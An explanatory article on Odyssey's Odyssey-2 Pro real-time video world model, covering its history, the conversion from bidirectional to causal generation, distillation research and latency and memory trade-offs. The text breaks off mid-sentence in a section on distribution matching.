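# Odyssey-2 Pro: A World Model That Generates Video in Real Time and Changes It on Text Instructions

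## What Odyssey released in January 2026

Odyssey-2 Pro is an AI model that generates video while someone watches and changes the video when the viewer types a new instruction. Its maker, Odyssey, is a startup in Palo Alto, California. The company calls the product a world model, a term that people in the field apply to several quite different kinds of AI.

A session begins with a line of text. Odyssey's developer documentation gives the example of a close-up portrait of a woman in soft, directional light, with a blurred background and a steady camera. While the video plays, the user types "The woman paints her face with green paint," and the woman begins to do so in the same shot. Odyssey labels this second line "midstream". A midstream prompt is any text instruction that arrives while the video is running, and the continuous session it alters is a stream. In a more demanding example from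 the same page, the first prompt describes a painter working on a picture of a fireplace, and the midstream prompt has the painted flames come to life and set the canvas on fire.

A stream can also start from a picture. A sample program from Odyssey uploads an image with the prompt "A cat" and then sends the instruction "Pet the cat". The service resizes the picture to 1280 by 704 pixels, or 704 by 1280 for portrait format. Harvey (2026), in *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*, gives the example of a laughing baby joined by a kitten on request. These demonstrations show what the product is for, but not how often it carries out an instruction as the user intended.

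Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's co-founder and chief executive, announced the model on January 23, 2026, in *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here*. The model generates 720p video, which ordinarily means 720 lines of pixels, at 22 frames per second, slightly below the 24 used in cinema film. On the same day, Odyssey opened a public developer interface that lets other companies' software start and steer video streams. Cameron's title compares the release to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which wrote passable text some years before ChatGPT became widely used.

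Cameron also wrote that the model "can run for minutes", but in the developer interface Odyssey caps a single interactive stream at 150 seconds, or 3,300 frames, after which a program has to start another. At 22 frames per second, each frame takes about 45 milliseconds. The documentation still says 50, which is the figure for the previous model. Much of the surrounding text also repeats the previous model's announcement with the name changed, so the January announcement is the better guide where it disagrees with the documentation.

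Odyssey-2 Pro is no longer the company's newest model. Popa (2026), in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*, reported the launch of a successor in October 2026.

### How such a model makes a picture

Odyssey has published little about how Odyssey-2 Pro works internally, but more about Odyssey-2 Max, a sibling model roughly three times its size. *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) describes Max as an autoregressive diffusion transformer that works in a continuous latent space. It also calls autoregressive prediction the foundation of the whole Odyssey-2 series, so Pro is autoregressive too. Pro is probably also a diffusion transformer that works in a continuous latent space, since Cameron presents Max as a scaled-up member of the same family, but Odyssey has not confirmed this.

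The terms themselves come from open research. A frame is one still picture in a video. At 1280 by 704 pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel, a frame comes to about 2.7 million numbers, and a second of video at 22 frames to almost 60 million. Most of these are redundant, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. Video models therefore usually work on a latent, a compressed numerical representation of the frames. One network, the encoder, turns pixels into latents, and another, the decoder, turns latents back into pixels. Suppose that the encoder shrinks each side of the picture eightfold and keeps 16 numbers for every cell of the smaller grid. A frame then takes about 225,000 numbers, a twelfth of what it took before. Many encoders also pack several consecutive frames into one latent. (These figures are an illustration. Odyssey has not published its own.)

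To produce a new latent, a diffusion model starts from random numbers and gradually removes the noise. Odyssey-2 Max uses a version of this method called flow matching. Let z be the latent of a real piece of video and ε a set of random numbers of the same size. In training, the network receives a mixture of the two, (1 − s)ε + sz, where s is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that its output comes close to z − ε, the direction from the noise to the real latent. To generate a new latent, the program starts from pure noise at s = 0, uses the network to compute a direction, moves part of the way along it, and repeats until s reaches 1. Each pass through the network is called a denoising step.

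Going from pure noise to a picture in one step would give a blur, because many pictures are still possible at that point and the network's best single answer points towards their average. After a short step, fewer pictures remain possible, so the next direction is more definite. However, each step takes time, and a model that streams 22 frames per second has very little time for each frame.

Odyssey-2 Max computes these directions with a transformer, the type of network also used in large language models. A transformer for video cuts the latents into small patches and computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention then connects the patches by comparing the query of one patch with the keys of others, converting the matches into weights that add up to one, and blending the values in those proportions. In the portrait, a patch on the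 woman's cheek can use information from the patch that contains her hand, or from the same cheek half a second earlier.

Autoregressive generation means that the model produces a sequence step by step, using each output as input to the next step. Language models write text this way, one word fragment at a time. Cameron (2025), in *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, uses a sum to explain why a longer input makes the next step easier to predict. Nearly anything could follow "=" alone, but the symbol after "2+3=" is almost certain. Similarly, a single frame of a hand near a face doesn't show whether the hand is rising or falling, but a few more frames do.

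### What Odyssey means by a world model

In its documentation, Odyssey defines Odyssey-2 Pro as an "action-conditioned world model". The model takes in how the scene stands now, the earlier states and actions that led up to it, and the action that has just arrived. From these it predicts the state that follows, which it delivers as a frame of video. With x for frames and a for actions, it samples from

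p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next frame given all the frames and actions so far. When the woman paints her face, the action is the typed sentence.

The definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns to predict the results of its actions, and can practise on those predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave the predictive part its current name. They divided a game-playing agent into a large world model and a small controller. The world model first learned from recorded observations of the game, without being given a task. The controller then learned to play with the world model's help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) divides the world model into an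 encoder that compresses each picture and a recurrent network that forecasts the next compressed picture. On a task in VizDoom, a test environment built on the shooting game Doom, the controller practised entirely inside the forecasts and then coped with the real game without further training. The survey traces the basic design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber; the 2018 version used newer tools.

*DreamTest* (2026), a paper on finding failures in trained agents, still defines a world model as one that learns how an environment evolves in response to an agent's actions. The model it describes predicts observations, rewards and the end of an episode, whereas Odyssey's definition includes only the frame. Anyone who wanted to train an agent inside a stream would therefore have to work out from the picture whether the agent had succeeded.

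The second difference is what counts as an action. A game controller has a few buttons, and each does a known thing. A typed sentence can ask for something that nobody in the scene could do, such as making painted flames catch fire, which is more like editing the world than acting in it. The formula is the same in both cases, but learning is harder with text because the range of possible sentences has no limit and recorded video rarely comes with the instruction that would have caused it.

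A frame also doesn't show the full state of a scene. An object behind a closed door is part of the state but doesn't appear in the frame. Cameron acknowledges in *The Dawn of a World Simulator* that the model has to infer the underlying state from what it observes. This is partly why the formula includes the history.

Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's other founder and its technical chief, insists on the reinforcement-learning sense of "world model". In *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, Hawke (2026) complains that the term now covers too much and proposes to keep it for models that learn how the world evolves. Hawke prefers "spatial intelligence" for models of 3D scene structure, which learn how the world appears. World Labs, for example, builds explorable 3D scenes from text, images or video. Harvey reports that such a scene takes about five minutes to make, and it doesn't have to include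 any prediction of what happens next. Behaviour models learn what to do in a given situation. They include the systems that drive a car or move a robot arm, and researchers call the part that chooses the actions a policy. Hawke concedes that the boundary between world models and behaviour models isn't strict, because a model that predicts a scene with people in it must also model some of how people behave. In the portrait, for instance, the user says what the woman does, and the model has to generate the movements of her hand.

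Hawke has a stake in this scheme, which puts Odyssey in the category that keeps the name. Hawke adds that the path from spatial intelligence to more general AI is unclear. Others use the term differently. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026), published two days before Odyssey's release, calls the company's own system a multimodal world model. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses the term more loosely, for any internal representation an AI has of the environment. A language model might have a world model in that sense, which Hawke classifies separately under "proxy world models". Still, the definition Hawke prefers is older than Odyssey and does not depend on the company's interests. Users can also test for what it describes by checking whether the scene keeps changing by itself and whether it changes differently when someone intervenes.

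### The company and its earlier models

Both founders had worked on self-driving cars. According to *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models* from Air Street Press, which an early investor in Odyssey publishes, Cameron had built the self-driving startup Voyage and then worked at Cruise, while Hawke was on the founding team of Wayve. The two spent time together at a conference in London in 2023 and started Odyssey later that year. Samsung Next and Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, invested in February 2026, but *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next* (Cameron, 2026) doesn't give the amount. In June 2026 Odyssey announced a further $310 million, at a valuation of $1.45 billion, from a group of investors led by Natural Capital that included Amazon.

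In a talk that the same investor summarised in Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, Hawke named two lessons from his work on driving that bear on the design. One is that a simple model trained purely from data "almost always wins" against a system of hand-built parts. The other is that general models overtake narrow ones. Odyssey's plans changed before it reached its present product. In *A new frontier for generative models*, Cameron (2024) described the aim as cinematic, interactive worlds for film and games, and the training material as 3D data that was hard to capture.

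Odyssey-1, the first model the public could try, followed in May 2025. It streamed video at up to 30 frames per second, and users steered it with a key, a tap on the screen or a joystick. In *Introducing Odyssey-1*, Cameron (2025) compared the experience to "exploring a glitchy dream" and acknowledged that Odyssey had given up some generality for stability. A model that generates video from its own earlier output can drift away from its training data. To keep the video steady for five minutes or more, Odyssey gave the model a final round of training on a small set of places it had filmed densely.

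Odyssey-2, released in October 2025, took typed instructions about any subject, whereas Odyssey-1 took directions for moving through a place. By the company's own figures, Odyssey-2 was also slower, at 20 frames per second. Cameron wrote at the time that the company was still exploring navigation and long-term memory, which had been the focus of Odyssey-1.

Odyssey-2 Pro still takes typed instructions and generates two more frames per second than Odyssey-2. Cameron describes it as "significantly larger" than Odyssey-2, with a higher resolution and more training video and interaction data, and says the extra size improves its physics and makes its behaviour more lifelike. Odyssey has not disclosed its size. In the talk, Hawke described the gains from increasing a model from one billion to fifteen billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the investor's summary does not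 give either figure as Pro's size.

Odyssey made typed steering possible by changing how it trained the model. Cameron (2025) explains in *Introducing Odyssey-2* that Odyssey-2, like most video models, first used both past and future frames, and that the company then had to train it to use only past ones.

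## Predicting each frame from the past alone

Odyssey-2 began as a bidirectional video model, which generates all the frames of a clip together. Such a model starts from noise for the whole clip, and at every denoising step each frame can draw on every other frame, including later ones. If the prompt asks for a cup to fall off a table at the end, the model can place the cup near the edge in the first frame because it is generating the fall at the same time. In the Odyssey-2 announcement, Cameron acknowledges that this method suits clips with a fixed ending. But it is a poor fit when a viewer wants a different ending halfway through, because the model has already generated the ending and the opening frames that lead up to it.

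### One clip or a chain of frames

Call the frames x₁ to xₙ and the prompt c. A bidirectional model samples from

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c),

a single probability distribution over complete clips. The prompt has to be finished before sampling starts. A causal model computes each frame only from earlier frames and from inputs already received, so it samples from a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | a₁, …, aₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ).

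Here aₜ is whatever the user sends before the model starts on frame t, and a₁ is the opening prompt. (The formula given earlier for Odyssey's definition numbers each action one lower. The content is the same.)

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over clips splits into factors of this kind, including a bidirectional model's. To be interactive, a model must also be able to sample the factors one at a time, and a bidirectional network has only learned to produce the clip as a whole. The factor for frame t must also contain no action later than aₜ. A model that received all the instructions in advance could show the woman in Odyssey's portrait example reaching for her brush before the instruction to paint takes effect.

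Take four frames, with the user acting at the third. The opening prompt a₁ describes the portrait, a₂ is empty, a₃ is the instruction to paint her face green, and a₄ is empty again. The causal model samples from

p(x₁ | a₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, a₁, a₂) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂, a₃) · p(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃, a₁, …, a₄).

The model computes and shows x₁, then x₂. Then the user types a new instruction, a₃. The first two factors don't contain a₃, so the frames already shown remain valid. The third frame has to follow from a woman sitting still and also obey the instruction, so the tip of a brush might appear at the edge of the picture. The fourth frame continues from there.

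With a bidirectional model, x₃ and x₄ exist before the viewer sees x₁. The program could start again with a prompt that includes the painting, but the new clip would probably show a different woman, possibly with the brush already in her hand, and would contradict the two frames the viewer has watched. It could instead keep x₁ and x₂ and regenerate only the last two frames. That can work if the network has learned to continue a clip, but the program is then sampling the future given the past, which is the causal factorisation in coarser steps. The user also has to wait for the whole block, and an instruction that arrives at frame 4 is again too late.

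The two kinds of model therefore differ partly in how many frames they generate at once. Most autoregressive video models generate a short chunk of frames at a time (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Forcing*). Frames within a chunk can depend on each other in both directions, but each chunk depends only on the chunks before it. Because the frames in a chunk are generated together, an instruction can take effect only when a new chunk begins.

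In the announcement of Odyssey-2 Max, Cameron names Sora, Veo, Kling and Runway as bidirectional models that cannot support this kind of interaction. This is a sound description of how such models work, but their makers may be able to overcome the limitation, since Odyssey-2 also started from a bidirectional model.

### What the network outputs

Each factor in the product is a distribution over possible next frames, and an autoregressive diffusion model samples from it by denoising. The method Odyssey has disclosed for Max is flow matching. As before, training mixes noise ε with a real latent, here the latent zₜ of frame t, into yₛ = (1 − s)ε + szₜ, with s between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the network v to make the following quantity small:

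L = E[ w(s) · ‖ v(yₛ, s, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ) − (zₜ − ε) ‖² ].

The E stands for an average over training clips, frames, noise and values of s. The weight w(s) sets how much each noise level counts, and the double bars with the square add up the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level, the past latents and the actions so far. (Zhu and colleagues count s in the other direction, from clean to noisy, so their target has the opposite sign.)

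The model outputs a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each number in the latent should change as s increases. Suppose one number is 0.8 in the real latent and −0.4 in the noise. At s = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of s gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the value in the real latent. Different starting noise leads to different frames, which is how the model represents a range of possible futures without listing their probabilities.

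The network tends to average over possible pictures. Small denoising steps keep this averaging harmless, but Zhu and colleagues show that it does a lot of damage when the training target is the finished frame.

### Turning a bidirectional model into a causal one

Developers usually start with a bidirectional model because it has already learned how things look and move from pretraining on large amounts of video. Zhu and colleagues started with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, an open model from Alibaba. This version generates 81-frame clips at 832 by 480 pixels.

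The next step is to limit each frame to using itself and earlier frames. In a transformer, attention gives every patch a weight for every other patch. A causal attention mask sets the weights for all later frames to zero, while patches in the same frame can still use each other. With four frames, full attention allows 16 pairings, since each frame can use all four. The mask leaves ten, since the first frame can use only itself, the second can use itself and the first, and so on. Later frames cannot change the results for a past frame, so the program can store those results, which is the idea behind the KV cache.

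A model that has relied on later frames works badly when the mask hides them, so it needs more training to learn to predict without them. In teacher forcing, the model receives real past frames and learns to denoise the next one. Doing this separately for each frame would be slow, so developers commonly feed in the whole clip twice, once clean and once noisy, and set the mask so that noisy frame 3, for example, can read clean frames 1 and 2 as well as itself. The model then trains on every frame of the clip in a single pass.

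Diffusion forcing, a rival method that many researchers preferred, adds a separate amount of noise to each frame, so the model learns to predict from noisy past frames. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong preparation because the model works from finished frames when it generates video, and their experiment supports them. On VisionReward, an automatic score meant to track human judgements of video, the model trained with teacher forcing scored 3.34 and the one trained with diffusion forcing scored 1.58. The teacher forcing model was only slightly better at following instructions, scoring 32 against 30. Diffusion forcing produced more clips with strong motion, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to images breaking down, which the motion measure counts as movement.

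The model must also learn to respond to actions, which requires examples of video paired with whatever steered it. It needs to receive each instruction at about the moment when the change begins. If a caption covers a whole clip but the woman only begins to paint after two seconds, a model that receives the caption at the first frame learns that instructions take effect after an unpredictable delay.

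*Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the available training data is. It describes a world model that users steer by moving the camera. Scenes rendered in a game engine came with exact camera positions and control inputs. The team's internal gameplay recordings had control logs but no camera positions, and recordings of human players and web videos had neither. The team converted all of this data into a common format, the camera's path in metric units, and trained the model on that.

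Duan and colleagues also converted a bidirectional model, one that generates sound as well as pictures. They trained it first with teacher forcing and then on histories it had generated itself. The second phase is necessary because real past frames are available only in training. In use, the model works from its own earlier output, including any errors, and without the second phase those errors can build up into drift.

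### A short cut that blurs the picture

Real-time generation also requires distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower one in fewer denoising steps. Two well-known open methods, CausVid and Self Forcing, combine distillation with the conversion to a causal model by using a bidirectional model as the teacher for a causal student. In Self Forcing, the teacher generates complete clips and the program saves the partly denoised versions. The student then receives a noisy frame with the frames before it, and learns to predict the teacher's finished frame directly.

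Zhu and colleagues identified a flaw in this. The teacher used later frames to finish the clip, and the student cannot see them. For example, two clips could have the same noisy version of frame 3 but different noisy versions of frame 4. The teacher might then finish frame 3 with the woman's hand raised in the first clip and lowered in the second, so the student gets the same input both times but has two different correct answers. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.9 when the hand covers it and 0.1 when it doesn't. If the student answers 0.9, its squared errors over the two clips total 0.64, but if it answers 0.5, they total only 0.32. Minimizing squared error therefore produces a half-transparent hand, and over a whole frame this appears as blur.

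The missing condition, which the paper calls frame-level injectivity, is that each noisy frame, together with its past, must lead to exactly one finished frame. A bidirectional teacher meets this condition for whole clips but not for single frames. The proof shows that this failure has a probability above zero whenever the teacher's version of a frame depends on the other frames, which it nearly always does. Experiments are needed to show how much harm this does in practice.

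Self Forcing's second phase of distillation, which scores the student's whole output for realism, does not fully repair the damage. Zhu and colleagues tested this by starting the phase from a bidirectional model that could already generate in a few steps, leaving only the switch to causal attention to learn. The result was still clearly worse than when the student stayed bidirectional, so the damage has to be repaired before the second phase.

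They solve this by making the teacher causal first. They trained Wan 2.1 with teacher forcing for 2,000 steps on 3,000 synthetic clips, then used it as the teacher for 1,000 steps in the first phase of distillation. The second phase was the same as in Self Forcing. The teacher now uses the same past frames as the student, and each noisy frame corresponds to one clean frame. The table compares the two kinds of teacher, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

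| Measure | Chunks of three latents: bidirectional teacher | Chunks of three latents: causal teacher | One latent at a time: bidirectional teacher | One latent at a time: causal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench total (general video quality) | 82.00 | 84.04 | 81.83 | 83.75 |
| Dynamic Degree (amount of motion) | 24 | 68 | 2 | 64 |
| VisionReward | 3.33 | 6.33 | 1.95 | 6.20 |
| Instruction following | 38 | 56 | −4 | 42 |

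The damage is greatest when the model generates one latent at a time. The motion score of 2 means that the video hardly moves. In a chunk of three, the student can use neighbouring frames to generate each one, so each frame is less uncertain. The VBench total barely reflects this, because most of its prompts involve little motion. For the other measures in the table, Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with a lot of movement.

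The practical gain is smaller than the table suggests. The developers' own release of Self Forcing scores 57 for motion, 5.82 on VisionReward and 48 for following instructions, much better than the retrained version in the table. The new method beats that release by 19, 9 and 17 percent, and runs at the same speed. It also beats the original Wan 2.1, which scores 61, 5.28 and 42. This shows that a causal model need not look worse than the bidirectional model it came from, though it doesn't prove that a model loses nothing by not using future frames, because distillation also changes these scores. These results are for a small model and five-second clips. The human ratings also favoured the new method, but they came from ten people judging ten prompts.

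### What Odyssey has disclosed, and about which model

When Odyssey announced Odyssey-2 in October 2025, it credited a "novel multi-stage training pipeline" with moving the model from bidirectional to causal behaviour, but gave neither the stages nor the method. In April 2026, it listed training stages for a different model, Max. Pretraining on large amounts of video teaches Max how scenes usually change. A second stage teaches it to respond to actions and to signals for particular tasks, and a third makes it stable over long rollouts.

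These stages look much like the open recipe, but Odyssey doesn't say when Max becomes causal or whether it was ever bidirectional. Cameron attributes Max's improved physics to "next-state prediction under a causal training regime", which would fit a model that was causal from the beginning or one that became causal before most of its training.

There is no comparable account of Odyssey-2 Pro. The definition in Odyssey's documentation implies that Pro is causal, but other details have to be inferred from related models.

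| Question | Odyssey-2 | Odyssey-2 Pro | Odyssey-2 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each frame depend only on the past? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it start as a bidirectional model? | Yes | Undisclosed, but likely | Undisclosed |
| Is it a diffusion transformer that uses flow matching? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but likely | Yes |
| What were the training stages? | Several, without details | Undisclosed | Three, with short descriptions |
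| How large is it? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; about a third of Max | Undisclosed |

Cameron has called autoregressive diffusion transformers the state of the art for world models, which is further evidence that Pro is one. Pro probably also went through some version of the same conversion, since it appeared only three months after Odyssey-2.

Pro may lack some details of Max's design, since the announcement presents several of them as innovations. Max receives actions as embeddings, lists of numbers that can represent a sentence as easily as a joystick movement, and it receives them anew for every latent. Odyssey also says that it trained Max on sequences up to 20 times longer than in earlier work. Odyssey may have developed these features to address Pro's shortcomings, or Pro may already have them. It is also unclear how many frames Pro generates at a time, although the experiments with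 chunks suggest that this choice affects quality a good deal.

Nothing public shows whether Odyssey ran into the blurring problem. Odyssey-2 and Pro came out before *Causal Forcing*, so the company could not have taken the solution from that paper, though it may have found its own. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the APT2 method, whose code is not public, starts its distillation in a way that agrees with their theory.

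Max has about three times as many parameters as Pro and used ten times as much computation in training. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data processed, so Max probably processed about three times as much data as Pro. This estimate is rough because longer sequences take more computation for the same amount of video, and the data could include the same clips more than once.

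### What the model learned from

Odyssey's documentation says that Pro learned from "decades of video data". The same phrase appears in the announcement of Odyssey-2, although the company says Pro was trained on more video, so the phrase is not a measurement of Pro's training set. In *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, Cameron writes of "trillions of observations" in video and interaction data. If each observation were a frame, one trillion of them at 22 frames per second would last more than 1,400 years. The two descriptions are consistent only if an observation is something smaller, such as a patch of a frame. The amount of training material can't be determined from either description, and Odyssey has published no list of sources.

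Odyssey has also not explained what its interaction data consists of, which is a more serious gap. Cameron writes in the same post that learning from video is "inherently causal" because video records how the world changes over time. But in the technical sense, a causal model is only one that doesn't use future frames, and it can still mistake an earlier event for the cause of a later one. In recorded street scenes, people often put up umbrellas just before the rain gets heavy. A model trained only on such scenes might respond to "everyone opens an umbrella" by making it rain. To learn that umbrellas don't cause rain, it needs examples in which somebody intervenes for unrelated reasons, such as a game player pressing buttons to see what happens. Outsiders can't judge whether Odyssey's data contains enough of these examples.

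The company's account of its training data sources has changed. In 2024, Cameron told investors and the public that Odyssey had "a novel source of training data", the 3D captures it then planned to use to build worlds for film and games. In *World Models: a trillion dollar opportunity* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, Cameron describes a pyramid with internet video at the base. Above it are recordings of robots, bought from data companies, and then gaming data. The narrow top is footage made to order for a particular use. For example, a company might pay a doctor to explain a topic on camera.

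More data is not always better. Cameron says that a model meant for real cars should not learn to drive from Grand Theft Auto, but also that a model needs examples of what not to do. Odyssey chooses its mix of data by changing the filters and measuring the results. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, who has invested in Odyssey, asked whether the company works with firms that put cameras on workers. Cameron described a growing market for such recordings, including footage from factory lines and from people paid to play games, but did not name a supplier.

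Cameron returned to the subject in an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, published on December 5, 2026 (羅, 2026, *機器人會自己插電 美新創估1年內進家庭*). *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026) reports the remarks on data. Cameron said that early models learned from video scraped off the internet, a practice that is now the subject of lawsuits. In the past year or so, companies have begun to offer an alternative by fitting workers with cameras and licensing the first-person recordings, which Cameron admitted sounds dystopian. Odyssey now combines internet video, licensed recordings of this kind, and physics simulation.

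The dispute over scraping also involves much larger companies. Proof News' *Nvidia Scrapes YouTube, Eyes Netflix, Discovery to Train New Video Model* draws on internal messages about collecting material for a model called Cosmos. Nvidia managers told staff that the videos were for research. A person familiar with the project said this label was a way around the duty to use licensed data.

None of this shows where Pro's videos came from. Cameron was describing the company's mixture in the second half of 2026, whereas Pro was ready by January. Cameron also said that many of the marketplaces for recorded work had only appeared in the preceding twelve months, so licensed footage probably plays a smaller part in Pro than in Odyssey's newer models. Pro's main source was very likely internet video, but Odyssey has not said which videos it used or on what terms it obtained them.

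## Keeping up with playback

At 22 frames per second, a new frame is due every 45.5 milliseconds. In that time the service has to denoise, decode the result into pixels, store what later frames will need and send the picture to the viewer. If the encoder packs four frames into each latent, as it does in many open models, a new latent is due every 182 milliseconds.

The model needs to keep up with playback only on average, because the player can hold a few finished frames in reserve. A slow step doesn't freeze the picture unless the reserve has run out. A larger reserve therefore gives smoother video, but it also delays the response to a new instruction, because the frames already in reserve can't show its effect.

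### Frame rate and response delay

Throughput is the number of frames a system produces per second. Response delay is the time from an instruction to the first frame that shows its effect. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes a 30-frame clip in one second as a single batch. It runs at 30 frames per second, but the user waits a second for every response. In studies of pens, touchscreens and mice, the shortest delay people notice is about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

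If a model generates k frames at a time and only just keeps up with playback at 22 frames per second, each chunk takes k/22 seconds. An instruction that arrives at a random moment waits, on average, half that time for the next chunk to begin and then the full time for that chunk to finish. The average delay is 1.5 × k/22 seconds, which is 68 milliseconds for single frames, 273 for four frames and 818 for twelve (three latents of four frames, a common chunk size in open models). Decoding, the reserve and the network connection add to this.

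Developers still use chunks because processing frames in chunks makes better use of the hardware. The GPU loads the network's weights and the stored past from memory on every pass, however many frames it is working on, so larger chunks mean fewer loads per frame. Chou and colleagues also found that processing one latent at a time can give a GPU too little work to keep all its parts busy.

The result can be a high frame rate with a long delay. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes a world model that streams 720p video at up to 16 frames per second on one RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, but takes 1.2 seconds to show the effect of an action. *Helios* (2026) reports 19.5 frames per second for a 14-billion-parameter model on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. That is close to Odyssey-2 Pro's rate, but Chou and colleagues measured a response delay of 2.5 seconds on a B200, a newer and faster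 GPU. Bidirectional models are even slower to respond because they generate each clip as a whole. According to Odyssey's documentation, they need one to two minutes to generate five seconds of footage. In the same B200 tests, the small version of Wan 2.1 took 30 seconds to generate a clip, and a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 took 118 seconds.

Splitting the work between several GPUs can have the same effect. If each GPU runs some of the network's layers and passes its result to the next, several chunks are in progress at once. The slowest GPU then sets the frame rate, but each chunk still has to pass through all of them. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of StreamDiffusionV2, an open system of this kind, on four H100s. It produced 30 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels, with an estimated delay of 2.2 seconds.

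Cameron gave both a frame rate and a response delay for Odyssey-1, which could show a new frame as little as 40 milliseconds after a key press. The announcement of Pro gives only a frame rate. Delay matters less for Pro, because an extra quarter of a second would bother someone steering with a joystick but hardly bother someone who has just spent several seconds typing a sentence. Odyssey could therefore have used larger chunks for Pro than for Odyssey-1, but it hasn't said whether it did.

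### Storing the past

The program can't simply reprocess the whole video for each new frame, because a long video contains too many tokens, the patches that enter the transformer. As an illustration, this calculation uses proportions typical of open models, not Odyssey's own design. In Wan 2.1, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels in four consecutive frames. At Odyssey's picture size of 1280 by 704, each latent, which represents four frames, has 80 × 44 = 3,520 tokens. A 150-second stream has 3,300 frames, or 825 latents, and so about 2.9 million tokens.

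To generate the last latent from scratch, the network would have to process all 2.9 million tokens at every denoising step, although only 3,520 of them are new. Over the whole stream, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 825 = 340,725 latents instead of 825, or 413 times as many. It has 182 milliseconds to generate each new latent, so it would have less than half a millisecond, on average, for each latent it processes.

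The KV cache removes this repetition by keeping the keys and values of past tokens. It doesn't need to keep the old queries, because the network only has to compute outputs for the new tokens. The new latent goes through the network alone, and attention compares its queries with the stored keys. But attention still takes longer as the video gets longer. By the end of the example, each attention operation compares 3,520 queries with 2.9 million keys, for a total of about 10 billion pairs.

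The cache also takes up memory, because it stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. A small network with 30 layers, 1,536 numbers per key or value and two bytes per number would store 2 × 30 × 1,536 × 2 bytes, or about 184 kilobytes, per token. One latent would then take 650 megabytes and the whole stream 535 gigabytes, nearly seven times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. But the total depends heavily on the encoder. Runway's model uses only 757 tokens for a picture almost as large, and at that rate the stream would hold about 700,000 tokens instead of 2.9 million.

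Measurements on open models confirm the problem. *Forcing-KV* (2026) reports that when Self Forcing generates 30 seconds of 1080p video, the cache alone takes more than 60 gigabytes, and the model generates only 1.71 frames per second on an H200 GPU, even without counting the decoder. *ReWorld* (2026) reports that an unlimited cache at 720p uses up the GPU's memory well before a rollout is long enough to test how well the model remembers places.

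Real-time systems therefore keep only part of the earlier video, which affects how consistent a scene stays. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses the first frame and the latest 30 latents, about five seconds of video. Runway's model keeps six latents, or one second, plus 1,246 permanent entries that it writes at the start of a session.

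Programs can also shrink the cache. A transformer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and *Forcing-KV* found that some heads use little except the current chunk and the frame just before it. The program drops older entries for those heads, and for the others it drops parts of the picture that barely change from one frame to the next. This saves about 30 percent of the cache memory and makes Self Forcing up to 1.5 times as fast at 480p and 2.8 times as fast at 1080p, where the cache is larger.

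Filling the cache also takes time. The last denoising step works from a slightly noisy latent, so the keys and values it produces are slightly wrong. Most open models therefore run the finished latent through the whole network again to store clean ones. Chou and colleagues found that skipping this extra pass clearly damaged the picture, so they replaced it with a small network that corrects the noisy keys and values in about 2 milliseconds. Runway's model avoids the extra pass by keeping a separate cache for each of its four denoising steps, which takes four times the memory.

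Agarwal and colleagues give an example of how much time inefficient cache handling can waste. Runway's model makes 240 attention calls for each latent, and each call reads 5,788 entries, of which only 757 are new. In every call, the original software recalculated the position codes of all the stored keys and converted the whole cache to a compact 8-bit format. This upkeep took 70 milliseconds per latent, out of a total GPU time of 239 milliseconds. The deadline was 167 milliseconds. Doing both jobs only once for each entry, as it was added to the cache, reduced the upkeep to 6 milliseconds. Together with some smaller savings, this brought the time per latent down to 159 milliseconds, just inside the deadline.

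### From dozens of denoising steps to a few

The causal teacher in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues takes 48 denoising steps for each latent. Chou and colleagues measured 41.6 milliseconds for one pass through a network of the same size on a B200, before they optimised it. At that speed, 48 steps take two seconds and produce four frames, which last 182 milliseconds at 22 frames per second. A cache doesn't help, because each step still has to run the new latent through the network.

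Distillation does. The current approach for causal video models began with CausVid, which reduced the number of steps to four. Its main phase, distribution matching, doesn't require the student to follow the teacher's path from noise to picture, only to produce the same range of videos. The student generates a clip x, and the program adds noise to it to get xₛ. Two diffusion models then each estimate which way to change xₛ to make it more probable. One of them, r, has learned from real video and stays fixed. The other, f, keeps learning from the student's output. Training moves the student's parameters θ in the direction

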